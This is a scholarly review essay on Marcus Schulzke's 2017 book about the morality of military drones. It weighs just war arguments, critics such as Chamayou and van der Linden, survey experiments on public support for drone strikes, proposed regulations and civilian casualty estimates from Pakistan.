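# Marcus Schulzke's The Morality of Drone Warfare and the Politics of Regulation (2017)

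## The book and the debate over armed drones

Marcus Schulzke's *The Morality of Drone Warfare and the Politics of Regulation* (2017) examines the ethics of military drones, uncrewed vehicles that armed forces use to watch and attack people from a distance. Schulzke judges them by just war theory, the tradition of moral reasoning about when states may go to war and how they may fight. He concludes that most drones are morally defensible and that governments should regulate rather than ban them.

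Palgrave Macmillan published the 236-page monograph online on 26 October 2016 and in hardcover on 7 November, both with a copyright date of 2017. Schulzke was then Lecturer in International Relations at the University of York. For his doctorate in political science, which the University at Albany, New York, awarded him in 2013, he had studied how soldiers fighting insurgents reach ethical decisions. The book covers military drones of every type, including many still in development, whereas most writers on the subject deal only with aircraft. The dispute centres on two American aircraft, the Predator and the larger Reaper.

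### How a crew flies a Reaper

A Reaper's two-person crew works on the ground. The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while the sensor operator works the cameras and guides the weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet of January 2025, a launch crew at a forward airfield handles take-off and landing over a radio link that needs a clear line of sight to the aircraft, and a crew in the United States controls it by satellite for the rest of the mission. Gregory's *Drone geographies* traces that connection through a ground station at Ramstein Air Base in Germany and a fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic. Senior officers and military lawyers monitor the operations from an air base in Qatar, and image analysts in the United States study the video.

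The aircraft carries daylight and infrared cameras, radar, and a laser that marks a target for guided bombs and Hellfire missiles. It can stay over one place for a long time before anyone decides to fire. Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *An Ideology of the Drone*, explains that when the United States put missiles on such aircraft, the same crew could find a target and hit it. In the Balkans in the 1990s, the Predator carried only sensors, and its operators passed what they saw to commanders, who then ordered an airstrike by another aircraft.

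In September 2015, about a year before Schulzke's book came out, the 178th Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet listed attacking fleeting targets as the aircraft's main role and gathering intelligence as its second. The Air Force's 2025 fact sheet reverses the order. Public debate, though, has mostly concerned the Central Intelligence Agency's use of drones for targeted killing, the planned killing of a particular person or suspected militant. Jeangène Vilmer counts 122 American strikes in Pakistan in 2010, 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, with others in Yemen and Somalia. He adds that surveillance flights far outnumber such missions.

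### The terms of just war theory

Realists deny that morality applies once a war begins, and pacifists think that no war could meet morality's demands. Just war theorists look for a position between these views that justifies some wars and limits all of them. They distinguish *jus ad bellum*, which covers the decision to go to war, from *jus in bello*, which covers conduct within it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six principles under *jus ad bellum*. Just cause, last resort and proportionality come up constantly in the argument about drones, while legitimate authority, right intention and a reasonable prospect of success matter less. A war has a just cause only if it is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury, such as an invasion. Last resort rules out war while some less harmful way of achieving the just cause remains. Proportionality requires the good the war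 achieves to outweigh the harm it does.

Within a war, the principle of discrimination requires fighters to distinguish military objectives from civilians and to intentionally attack only military objectives. *In bello* proportionality allows attacks that fighters foresee will kill civilians, as long as the harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage gained. Necessity requires fighters to use the least harmful means feasible.

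People often confuse proportionality with necessity, and the difference matters for judging drone strikes. Judging proportionality means comparing an act with what would happen if nobody responded to the threat, and judging necessity means comparing it with all the other ways of responding. Killing an attacker who threatens someone's life would be proportionate, for example, but if the victim could knock the attacker out instead, it would be unnecessary and so wrong. A drone strike could therefore do less damage than any bombing raid and still be disproportionate, because the threat was too small to justify killing any bystanders.

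### A duty to use drones

The best-known moral case for drones is "Moral Predators", a 2010 article by the American philosopher Bradley Strawser in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Strawser, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that militaries are often morally obliged to use drones, not just permitted to.

He starts from a principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. If X orders Y to achieve a good goal, then, other things being equal, X must choose a means that does not violate justice or make the world worse, and may expose Y to a potentially lethal risk only if the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. A drone pilot at a base in Nevada runs no such risk from the enemy, so if a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander ought to send the drone.

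In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Jenkins (2014) recasts this as a short argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Jenkins sees little to dispute in the principle, since a police force with a bomb-disposal robot would be wrong to send an officer instead. He also accepts that drones usually reduce the danger to soldiers. He grants that remote crews may suffer psychologically, but surely less than people could be harmed on the missions they replace. The controversial premise, he says, is that using a drone usually sacrifices nothing of greater value.

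Critics have named several values that might be lost, including restraint about going to war. If drones make attacks politically easier, governments may order more of them. Jenkins replies that this ease would be welcome where force could stop a genocide, as in Rwanda in 1994, and that people must therefore judge case by case. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks drone strikes are wrong in themselves, but it doesn't address the concern that the bad cases will outnumber the good ones.

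Strawser's duty covers only agents engaged in a justified act, so it doesn't apply to an army fighting an unjust war. He also says that protecting soldiers must not put noncombatants at greater risk, and that a military should not use drones if they make it in any way harder to comply with *jus in bello*. His argument therefore depends on the factual claim that drones help pilots to discriminate, and the evidence for this is thin. The geographer Derek Gregory describes what Strawser offered in *Theory of the drone 11* (2013), a Geographical Imaginations post from a long series on Chamayou. Strawser cited an Israeli pilot's praise for a missile whose camera picture sharpens as it nears the target, and an analysis by the political scientist Avery Plaw of strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007. Gregory points out that this period ended long before the Obama administration stepped up the campaign.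 Plaw later extended his study to 2011 and found most of the strikes proportionate, but that chapter did not directly address discrimination.

### Chamayou's rejection

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou published *Théorie du drone* in Paris in 2013, and Janet Lloyd's English translation, *A Theory of the Drone*, followed in 2015. Chamayou says in the book that he wrote it to give opponents of drone policy arguments they could use.

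Part of Chamayou's case is that drone attacks are no longer war in the ordinary sense. In *The Kill Box*, an excerpt from his book, he defines warfare by combat and hunting by pursuit, and describes the world under the war on terror as a "hunting ground". When one side cannot be hit, the mutual danger that characterizes combat is gone.

Chamayou also attacks the ethics that Strawser and others built around the safety of the soldier. He traces it back to NATO's Kosovo campaign of 1999, when commanders told pilots not to fly below 15,000 feet. The height kept them clear of anti-aircraft fire, but it made the bombing less accurate and endangered the people NATO had come to protect. In 2005 two Israeli authors, Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, turned this kind of priority into a doctrine. They ranked a state's duty to protect its own soldiers above its duty to protect foreign bystanders in territory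 it does not effectively control. Chamayou objects that they had replaced the distinction between combatants and civilians with one between citizens and foreigners.

Chamayou grants that that objection does not apply to Strawser, who ranks the safety of civilians above the protection of soldiers. But he distrusts how easily Strawser resolves the dilemma by saying that the drone spares both the pilot and the bystander, so nobody has to choose between them. Chamayou answers that hitting a target precisely is no evidence that it was the right target, and he compares the drone to a guillotine, whose sharp blade does nothing to separate the guilty from the innocent. Jeangène Vilmer, who teaches the law of war to French officer cadets, thinks the comparison fails because a guillotine takes no part in identifying anyone, whereas a drone's cameras may show a man burying a bomb in a road. He agrees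 with Chamayou that clear images did not protect against bad inferences in "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked people whose names it did not know because their behaviour looked suspicious.

Some critics object to the lack of risk to drone crews. The just war theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must try to spare civilians and must accept some danger to themselves to do so. Drone crews cannot show their good faith by accepting such danger. Olsthoorn finds this objection odd, because a crewed aircraft flying low to prove its pilot's courage might endanger both the pilot and the people below. That seems right if an attack is going to happen anyway. But he also says that drones make attacks possible where a government would never send a crewed aircraft, and that these attacks cause civilian deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

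Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a drone strike with. Chamayou says, reasonably, that the comparison should be with other means available today for the same task, and he picks ground troops. A hand grenade kills within three metres, while a Hellfire missile kills within 15 to 20. Jeangène Vilmer picks the Tomahawk cruise missile, with a lethal radius of about 30 metres, because he thinks that without drones the United States would have gone back to missiles and bombs. Chamayou also suggests that it might have done nothing, since the civilian toll of cruder weapons could have been too damaging to its reputation. Jeangène Vilmer calls this optimistic and points out that the country fired missiles and dropped bombs before it had drones. That precedent is some evidence for his view, but it does not show that the United States would have attacked as often.

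### Schulzke's three theses

Schulzke's book appeared after these two positions had hardened, and he does not fully accept either. He sets out three theses in his introduction. The first is that drones are not inherently moral or immoral but make possible a range of good and bad conduct, which he calls their latent potential. The second is that most existing drones, and many in development, are morally defensible. The third is that settling the controversy depends on effective regulation, because so much depends on how people use drones and how engineers design particular models.

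Schulzke argues in chapter 2 that drones, as a class, improve the prospects of fighting justifiably without making misconduct much more likely. His defense of drones needs this premise because the claim that they can serve good and bad ends is true of a great many weapons and does not show that they are defensible. The premise combines a claim about what drones can do with a prediction that governments and armed forces will not be much more likely to engage in misconduct when they have them. The case for relying on regulation depends on that prediction.

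Schulzke answers Chamayou by name in the conclusion. Chamayou had asked how anyone could call machines with nobody aboard a "more humane" way of taking life. Schulzke stresses the word "more". He concedes that drones exist to kill and that every method of killing has harmful consequences, and he warns against idealizing drones. But if wars must be fought, he argues, it is better to fight them with weapons that destroy as little as possible, above all for the sake of bystanders who never agreed to take part. Jeangène Vilmer had made nearly the same reply in 2014. It answers the charge that calling any weapon more humane is nonsense, since the law of war already bans some weapons for the suffering they cause. It does not answer Chamayou's doubt about what would happen without drones, because "if wars must be fought" assumes that the fighting would have happened anyway.

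After the introduction, chapter 2 describes the types of drone and the idea of latent potential, and chapter 3 discusses common objections, including targeted killing, unreliability and arms races. Schulzke then applies *jus ad bellum* in chapter 4 and *jus in bello* in chapter 5. Chapter 6 covers autonomous drones, which could select and attack targets without direct human input. Schulzke proposes regulations in chapter 7, on political decisions and openness about drone operations, and in chapter 8, on the conduct of attacks. Chapter 9 is the conclusion.

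### Reception

The only full scholarly review found is Archambault's *A Good Guy with a Drone* (2020), an essay in *Contemporary Political Theory* that also discusses *Legal and Ethical Implications of Drone Warfare*, a collection edited by Michael Boyle (Routledge, 2017). Archambault, then at Durham University, places both books in a "second generation" of drone studies that has moved on from Strawser's wholesale acceptance of drones and Chamayou's wholesale rejection of them.

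He praises both books for offering new ways of thinking about the ethics of war. He values the concept of latent potential most in Schulzke's book, and thinks it might help scholars to treat remotely piloted and autonomous weapons within one framework. His overall judgement of the book is critical, though. He finds the discussion "highly decontextualized and abstract", with few references to what militaries have done with drones, and he regards the moral advantages Schulzke claims for drones as hypothetical until someone examines how militaries have used them. He also faults Schulzke for too quickly dismissing the possibility that having drones creates pressure to use them.

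Boyle and the contributors to his collection agree with Schulzke that drones are not immoral in themselves and that they mostly aggravate problems war already had. Unlike him, they refuse to judge a strike apart from the campaign it belongs to. Craig Martin describes a paradox in which the features that make drones look so compatible with the law of armed conflict may lead to more systematic violations of it. Stephanie Carvin wants the inquiry to focus on overall strategy. Archambault uses her point to argue against Schulzke that if targeted killings do not advance a war's aims, there may be no military advantage for their harm to be proportionate to, however carefully the crew selects its targets. He prefers the collection for these reasons, though he finds its chapters on humanitarian uses of drones idealized at times as well.

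## Separating objections to the weapon from objections to its use

Critics of armed drones often have in mind what the United States has done with them. To defend the weapon, Schulzke has to separate objections to drones themselves from objections to a policy or a misuse, which he does using the idea of latent potential.

### Latent potential and moral neutrality

Schulzke judges a weapon by its overall latent potential, not by particular misuses of it. Archambault explains that, on this view, even proof that drone crews had deliberately committed war crimes would not show that drones are immoral, since soldiers can commit war crimes with almost any weapon. The exceptions are the few weapons that nobody could ever use morally, mainly weapons of mass destruction.

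According to Archambault, Schulzke holds that weapons in themselves are "morally neutral". But Schulzke writes in the abstract of chapter 2 that drones are "not morally neutral", because they create some opportunities for action and inhibit others, and so direct what their users do.

Calling a weapon neutral can mean that it is neither right nor wrong in itself, which Schulzke accepts about drones, or that it makes no difference to how people behave, which he denies. A comparison with cruise missiles shows why. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), a study of American public opinion by Schulzke and the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, points out that a cruise missile takes minutes to arrive, during which a civilian may wander into the blast area. A missile fired from a drone takes a few seconds, and the drone's crew may have watched the place for days. Both weapons can kill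 civilians, but the drone's crew has more chances to hold fire.

Schulzke's own wording is the better guide to his view, and his argument depends on it. He claims that drones have moral advantages over comparable weapons, and a weapon that made no difference to conduct could not have any. But this reading also raises a problem for him. If crews' safety makes them more restrained, it may also make governments readier to attack, so he has to count any rise in the number of attacks as well as the gain in restraint.

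### Three questions for sorting objections

Schulzke argues largely by refuting critics one at a time, and he does not reduce his replies to a single test. These three questions are a reconstruction of how the replies work, not a list he gives:

- Would the objection apply equally to a crewed aircraft or a missile? If so, it is an objection to airstrikes or to a government's policy.
- Could a rule remove the problem? If so, it is a reason to regulate drones and not to ban them.
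- Does having the weapon change what people do? If so, the objection counts against drones even where another weapon could have done the same thing.

Targeted killing shows how they work together. In a passage on page 57 that Archambault quotes, Schulzke denies that drones caused the practice and calls them "one symptom of the American strategy of waging the War on Terror". Special forces, bombers and cruise missiles can also kill a chosen person, so giving up drones would not end targeted killing. The history of the practice supports his view. Israel has killed members of armed Palestinian groups with helicopters, aeroplanes, snipers and ground troops as well as drones.

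Rules could also address much of what people object to in targeted killing. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, considers a van carrying al-Qaeda militants. In Afghanistan in 2002 the van was a legitimate target because the country was a war zone. In Philadelphia the police would have to arrest the men and put them on trial. That year the United States attacked such a van in Yemen, which was neither a war zone like Afghanistan nor a place where anyone could make arrests. Walzer thinks the attack was justified if Yemen was closer to Afghanistan than to Philadelphia, though perhaps under tougher criteria than in a war zone. His distinction applies to any weapon, not only drones.

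The remaining question is whether having drones led the United States to kill more people in this way. In 1998, after the bombing of two American embassies, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda bases in Sudan and Afghanistan but did not keep up the attacks. After the attack on the USS Cole in October 2000, the CIA located Osama bin Laden's camp, but the Clinton administration did not strike it because surveillance photographs showed children's swings. Between 2001 and 2016, the United States launched hundreds of drone strikes in at least seven countries. The September 11 attacks explain part of that change, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of drones. But Schulzke later conceded some of the point, writing with Walsh in 2018 that drones had facilitated attacks in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia that might not have taken place without them.

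### Unreliability, screens, arms races and fighting without risk

Chapter 3 considers several other complaints: that drones are dangerously unreliable, put a screen between people and war, encourage worrying exchanges of technology between civilians and the military, and cause arms races. Schulzke thinks critics start from plausible concerns and take them too far.

Some of the unreliability is specific to drones. Current models fly more slowly than crewed aircraft and have poor defenses, and an enemy may hack them or feed them false signals. But these are faults of particular models, and a government can refuse to use a model that has them. The complaint about screens also applies to crewed aircraft, whose crews rely on sensors and guided weapons too, and it is harder to see what rule would fix the problem. Archambault cites Gregory's finding that crews can see a scene clearly without understanding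 it, and can badly misjudge what they see when they are watching over friendly troops.

Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, note that fifteen countries had followed the United States, Israel and Britain in acquiring armed drones by 2016, and that more than half of them had used the drones in strikes. Walzer finds a ban tempting as drones spread, since many future users will ignore any rules, but he doubts that it could work. He says the ban on poison gas has been fairly successful, but gas can drift back over the army that released it and soldiers find it horrifying, whereas drones don't frighten the armies that use them. Civilian and police drones are also becoming so common that he expects armed ones to follow.

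The asymmetry objection holds that it is unfair to kill people who cannot strike back. Schulzke answered it at length in a separate article, "The Morality of Remote Warfare" (2016), which the blog Knowledge Should Be Free summarized in 2021. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill one another only because each threatens the other, so the justification lapses when one side is safe. Schulzke replies that this argument would also forbid killing supply troops and soldiers who are not fighting at the time, a result Kahn does not accept. Jai Galliott objects that a drone crew runs no risk, whereas a pilot runs some. Schulzke answers that the pilot of an F-22 fighter attacking tribesmen without air defences is in no real danger either.

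In Suzy Killmister's version of the unfairness objection, an army that cannot reach its enemy's soldiers must surrender or attack civilians. Schulzke replies that remote weapons leave only some enemies with this choice, and that forcing an enemy to surrender is a normal aim of war. That answers the charge of unfairness but leaves open whether drone strikes lead to more terrorism. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge in their 2018 book that this is a real question and that surveys of the attacking country's public cannot settle it.

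### The argument that drones make war easier

The objection that governments with drones will fight more often fits Schulzke's distinction least well. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps made the best-known version in *Drone Warfare* (2014), and Walsh and Schulzke's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes: Does Reducing the Cost of Conflict Encourage War?* (2015) sets out its steps. Kaag and Kreps call the problem a moral hazard, a term from insurance for when people with cover may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage.

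Voters in democracies dislike losing soldiers, and leaders whose wars kill many of them risk losing office. Drones remove that risk while still harming people abroad. A president can look strong on defense without any "body bags coming home", in Kaag and Kreps's words. They therefore expect leaders to use force more readily, including where it is unlikely to succeed or is morally doubtful. They also fear that leaders will stop needing the public's permission to go to war.

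In chapter 4 Schulzke claims nearly the reverse about last resort, a principle of *jus ad bellum*. He says that drones bring substantial benefits for it and that new regulations can counter any risks. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun, whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss, give a reason to accept only part of this. A state that can carry out a small strike may avoid a large war, but its leaders may also turn straight to a strike without trying alternatives to killing, such as arresting a suspect or continuing to watch him. Schulzke's claim therefore holds if drone strikes replace wars but not if they replace arrests.

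Walzer thinks that the same moral limits apply to a drone as to a sniper's rifle, but he calls the drone "a dangerously tempting technology" because it is so easy to use. He worries that people who can attack easily will want to relax the limits so that they can attack more. His main example is the Obama administration's practice, reported by the *New York Times* in May 2012, of counting all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants. This made it much easier for officials to claim that the harm to civilians was proportionate. Walzer also fears that drones will lengthen the list of enemies. American officials tried to add drug dealers to the target list in Afghanistan, apparently until NATO allies stopped them, and the United States has begun to engage Islamist groups in West Africa whose ambitions are only local.

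In these cases, officials loosened rules, or tried to, during a campaign in which they relied on drones, but they might have done the same with other weapons. Walzer admits that government secrecy makes the record hard to judge. Still, if Walzer is right that drones are tempting, a rule may not remove the problem, because the people who must follow it are the ones who are tempted.

Craig Martin's "means-methods paradox" concerns a similar difficulty in the strikes themselves. The means are the drone and the system of people and equipment around it, and the methods are the ways a military uses them. Martin argues that how drone operators make decisions may lead to practices that systematically violate the principle of discrimination, and that the system itself may be responsible for those violations. Walzer's example suggests how this could happen. A crew could hit exactly the men it aimed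 at while its superiors had wrongly classed the bystanders as combatants.

Archambault objects that Schulzke never addresses this kind of argument. In his reading, Schulzke treats the decision to use force as if the available weapons had no influence on it, and relies on norms against aggression, the requirement of a just cause, and greater openness to address any remaining concern. If Archambault is right, Schulzke is more confident in the book than his own research justifies, because he and Walsh reported in 2015 that drones do have some influence on public support for war.

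### What the survey experiments found

In their first experiment, in January 2015, Walsh and Schulzke recruited 3,784 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each a mock news story about an American plan to use force in Yemen. Depending on the story, the plan involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to attack terrorists, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, stop mass killings, or save a government from violent overthrow. About 300 people read each of the twelve versions. Readers of the drone stories learned that no American personnel would be at risk. Everyone then rated the plan on a four-point scale from strong disapproval to strong approval.

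People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four aims. They also preferred drones to crewed aircraft, except for stopping mass killings, where strikes by crewed aircraft had more support. That result counts against the hope of the philosophers Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu that drones would make the public more willing to support humanitarian interventions.

The differences were small. Average ratings stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as support differed between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that unpopular wars would stay unpopular, though drones might determine whether more people supported or opposed a war when the public was closely divided.

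In chapter 5 of their 2018 book, they tested moral hazard more directly. Participants read that American forces planned to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants, again with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that the alternatives were likely to work, and half that they were unlikely to. If drones create a moral hazard, people who read about a drone strike should not care much whether there was another way. But good alternatives made people roughly 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, and the drop was similar for all three kinds of force.

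Walsh and Schulzke take this as evidence that drones do not make Americans more willing to fight when peaceful options exist. But neither alternative in their story was peaceful: one was dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops, and the other was flying in more Iraqi troops. The experiment shows that people would rather have Iraqis do the fighting if that is likely to work, even when Americans would be safe. It does not show how they would choose between a drone strike and either negotiation or an arrest.

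Later work casts doubt on whether drones raise support for using force. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, noticed a problem with the earlier design. Leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in special danger, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a more dangerous situation than people who read about a ground attack. The two groups would then be judging different conflicts as well as different weapons. In three experiments, McDonald and Walsh led participants to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather. Support no longer differed between the two.

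Alparone and colleagues studied the question in four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany between May and October 2022. Each participant read that their own country planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, and rated the plan from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones, a difference the researchers call small and potentially negligible. It was not statistically significant in the German sample.

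Some participants also read that drones would put none of their country's personnel at risk. They thought military deaths were less likely than other readers of the drone story did, but they were not significantly more supportive. This is some evidence against the moral hazard argument as applied to the public, which assumes that people back drone strikes because their own soldiers are safe. Information about the people under attack had a larger effect. Alparone and colleagues told one group that drone strikes have often killed civilians, and another that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. Support fell in both groups, by about twice as much as drones had raised it.

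### What surveys leave out about leaders

Together, these experiments are good evidence against the idea that drones make the public eager for war, but they provide much less evidence about governments. Walsh and Schulzke point out in both studies that elected officials decide when to fight, and that public opinion matters only as far as it influences them. Kaag and Kreps fear that leaders will stop asking for the public's approval, and a survey that asks people whether they approve cannot test that. Walzer describes how a president can order a drone strike in secret, without a vote in Congress and without asking citizens to risk their lives.

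The experiments also asked participants about one planned attack at a time, just after they had read a news story about it. In a campaign of hundreds of strikes, most citizens will not hear of a given attack until after it happens, if at all. Researchers also know less about foreign policy experts' views of drones than about the American public's, as Horowitz (2017) noted in comparing the two.

Walsh and Schulzke doubt that a small change in public opinion would sway a leader who is determined to go to war, but they think drones are likely to appeal to politicians who are "not strongly committed to the use of force". Drones could matter most to these leaders, because they might otherwise have decided against an attack. Better evidence of how often this happens would have to come from cases in which officials rejected a raid or a bombing and then approved a drone strike.

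## Regulating drone attacks instead of banning them

In chapter 4, Schulzke argues that drones have benefits for last resort and make it easier to satisfy the *jus ad bellum* principle of proportionality. He says their effect on the other principles varies too much between conflicts to generalize, and he finds no serious new problem that would justify a ban. In chapter 5, he adds that drones offer moral advantages in the fighting itself. A ban would give up those advantages to avoid dangers that, in his view, new regulations could counter. His argument depends on governments adopting and following the necessary rules.

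### Van der Linden's case for a treaty

In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, the philosopher Harry van der Linden (2016) disagrees with Schulzke and calls for an international treaty banning all armed drones. His main evidence is the CIA's campaign in Pakistan. He thinks that terrorists rarely pose a threat large enough to justify war, and that police work is usually the right response. By the time the Obama administration stepped up the strikes in 2009, al-Qaeda was much weaker, and most of the strikes were against suspected low-level militants with local aims. Secrecy and the absence of American casualties made the campaign easy to continue. He expects other countries to copy the practice and, given the American record, doubts that they will choose their targets carefully.

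Some defenders of targeted killing want a new body of law, stricter than the law of war and looser than the rules for police. The White House moved in this direction in May 2013, when it published standards that allowed a strike outside a war zone only if capture was not feasible and local authorities could not or would not deal with an imminent threat to Americans. Officials also had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be hurt. These standards were about as strict as a supporter of regulation could ask for, but van der Linden says that the administration mostly ignored them, and that they would have ruled out almost all its targeted killings if "imminent" had kept its ordinary meaning. He also fears that people will scrutinize killing on the scale of a war less closely once governments stop calling it war.

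Schulzke admits that the future harms of drones are uncertain, while countries that have them see benefits now. So he looks for something wrong with drone killing in itself, and finds it in what he calls "deadly surveillance", the long watching of a person before an attack. He doesn't think the crew's safety is what makes it wrong, since sailors who launch cruise missiles are about as safe.

Van der Linden's main example is the killing of Baitullah Mehsud, leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in August 2009. A drone crew fired at Mehsud while he was receiving an intravenous drip on the roof of his father-in-law's house. The strike also killed his second wife, his parents-in-law and seven bodyguards. Van der Linden does not doubt that Mehsud was responsible for many wrongful deaths. But he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that a fighter may attack an enemy only as a threat and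 not as a person, and he thinks the crew killed a sick man being cared for by his family.

This argument does not support a ban on every armed drone. Van der Linden grants that killing Mehsud at a meeting with his lieutenants would not have been inherently immoral, though he thinks the United States had no authority to fight in Pakistan. He also accepts strikes on militants planting a bomb in a war zone, adding that another weapon could usually carry out the strike once a drone had found them. A rule against attacking people at funerals, in sickbeds or at home with their families would address much of his objection. His doubt that governments will obey such rules is a stronger argument for a ban, but a ban would also require governments to join a treaty and obey it.

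### Three advantages in fighting

The first advantage Schulzke claims is that drone crews have no need to shoot in self-defense, because the people they see on screen cannot hurt them. A soldier who thinks someone is about to fire at him may shoot before he is sure, and rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how troops may use force, normally allow this. Commanders can instead require drone crews to wait, for example until a man carrying a rifle has done something hostile with it.

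The advantage is smaller when a crew is protecting troops on the ground, because a soldier may die if the crew waits. Archambault says Schulzke does not discuss this use of drones.

The second advantage is that restraint does less harm to the side that shows it. Strict rules make it more likely that the enemy will destroy the aircraft, but losing a drone does not turn the public against a war as losing soldiers can. A commander can therefore order a crew to call off an attack when a civilian walks into view, even at the risk of losing the aircraft. Archambault instead describes this advantage as a lower risk that enemies whom the crew spares will go on to attack friendly forces. That would be true only where no friendly forces are within the enemy's reach.

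The third advantage Schulzke sees in drones is that they make it easier to identify a target by sight before attacking. Rules can require a crew to confirm who the target is and to check for civilians and allied soldiers nearby. Archambault reports that Schulzke thinks the three advantages together would let armed forces tolerate little or no risk to civilians. Van der Linden objects to watching a target for a long time because it makes the killing personal. Both could be right, but civilians near the target would presumably prefer that the crew watch longer before attacking.

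Archambault also doubts that drones end the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians. A military that sends drones has already chosen to keep its troops out of danger, and Schulzke's evaluation starts only after that choice. Van der Linden also worries about putting troops' safety first, but concedes that in Pakistan ground troops would have killed more civilians than the drones did.

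### Rules for deciding to use force

Schulzke's central proposal in chapter 7 is transparency, so that citizens know enough about drone operations to decide whether to authorize them in particular cases. He hopes to prevent governments from using force without the public being able to object. This makes voters the main check on leaders, though the people most at risk live abroad and cannot vote. There is some reason to think the check could work, since Europeans in the survey experiments became less supportive of a strike when they learned that drones had often killed civilians.

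Schulzke also asks for clarity about which moral and legal rules apply. Walzer's example of the van in Yemen shows why this matters. Without a settled answer, a government can pick whichever rules permit the strike it wants. Brunstetter and Braun, in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, start from Walzer's distinction between "actual warfare" and lesser measures such as no-fly zones and pinpoint strikes. They use *jus ad vim* to mean the just use of force short of war. Van der Linden's fear that intermediate rules could make killing easier to justify applies here. The political theorist Christian Enemark suggests a safer default. As Lavallée (2021) explains in a *Book review* of Enemark's collection *Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Enemark would treat doubtful cases as outside war, where human rights law limits killing more tightly.

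Schulzke's third proposal is to separate military from law-enforcement roles, so that armed forces do not kill criminal suspects. Recent US military attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific show the danger of mixing these roles, whether or not the aircraft were drones. The military described its targets as "narco-terrorists". Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports at least 221 deaths by August 2026. The organization holds that law-enforcement rules applied and that the killings amount to extrajudicial executions.

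The last proposal in the chapter is more honest reporting of casualties, without which voters cannot judge the harm a campaign does. It would rule out practices like counting all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, as the Obama administration did. Van der Linden cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization that collected reports of each strike. By October 2014 it had names for only 703 of the 2,379 people killed in Pakistan. It had identified 295 of those 703 as members of an armed group, 84 of them in al-Qaeda. The public therefore had little evidence for official claims about who had died, though a missing name does not show that someone was a civilian.

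### Rules for carrying out attacks

In chapter 8 Schulzke wants armed forces to move from an ethics of virtue, which trains soldiers to have a good character, to an ethics of rules. Military virtues developed among people who faced danger together, as drone crews do not. Lavallée reports that Olsthoorn, in Enemark's collection, likewise concludes that courage and loyalty are no longer central for drone operators. Moving to rules would keep armed forces from relying on traits that a drone crew's work neither requires nor tests.

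Archambault sees a danger in this, borrowing a criticism from the political theorist Elke Schwarz. She argues that violent technologies turn ethics from a matter of judgement into a code that people apply blindly, so that they ask how to kill more effectively and forget to ask whether they should kill at all. Crews would still need judgement, because a rule against firing near civilians helps only if they can recognize a civilian.

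Schulzke would also make targeting procedures stronger and more absolute, since drone crews are safer than other fighters. If van der Linden is right about how officials read "imminent", the 2013 standards show why exceptions and vague words matter. An absolute rule would leave less room for such readings. But a rule against firing at anyone with family nearby would have spared Mehsud as well as his relatives, and he might have gone on to kill others.

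Many people contribute to a drone strike, and van der Linden thinks this "bureaucratic killing" weakens each person's sense of responsibility. A clearer chain of command would let everyone know who approved the attack, making it harder for that person to blame the rest of the team.

Finally, Schulzke proposes "video policing", an independent review of the video that drones record, so that a unit is not the only judge of its own conduct. An American airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 shows that a second review can find deaths that the first missed. The US military had acknowledged killing a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied more information, its Africa Command re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. This account comes from the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties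 in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) by the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department. But the command was reviewing its own strike, and it reached that result only after seven years and pressure from outsiders.

### What the casualty records show

Van der Linden used the Bureau's figures for Pakistan to estimate the share of the dead who were civilians, which is a rough test of whether drones discriminate well in practice. The middle column below shows the lowest count of civilian deaths divided by the lowest count of all deaths. The ranges reflect disagreement among reports of the same strikes.

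| Period | Estimated civilian share of deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–08 | 40% | 28–81% |
| 2009 | 22% | 14–45% |
| 2010 | 11% | 8–26% |
| 2011 | 14% | 8–42% |
| 2012 | 7% | 3–32% |
| 2013 | 0% | 0–4% |
| 2014 | 0% | 0–2% |
| 2015 (to 1 September) | 3% | 3–8% |

The ranges up to 2012 overlap too much to show a steady improvement, but even the highest estimate for 2013 is well below the lowest for 2009. Van der Linden concludes that the Americans did not take enough care at first. The figures also partly support Schulzke, because they suggest that the same kind of weapon can do much less harm when people use it differently. But they support Archambault's complaint that the advantages of drones are hypothetical too, since drones could already watch a target for hours in 2009 and many civilians still died.

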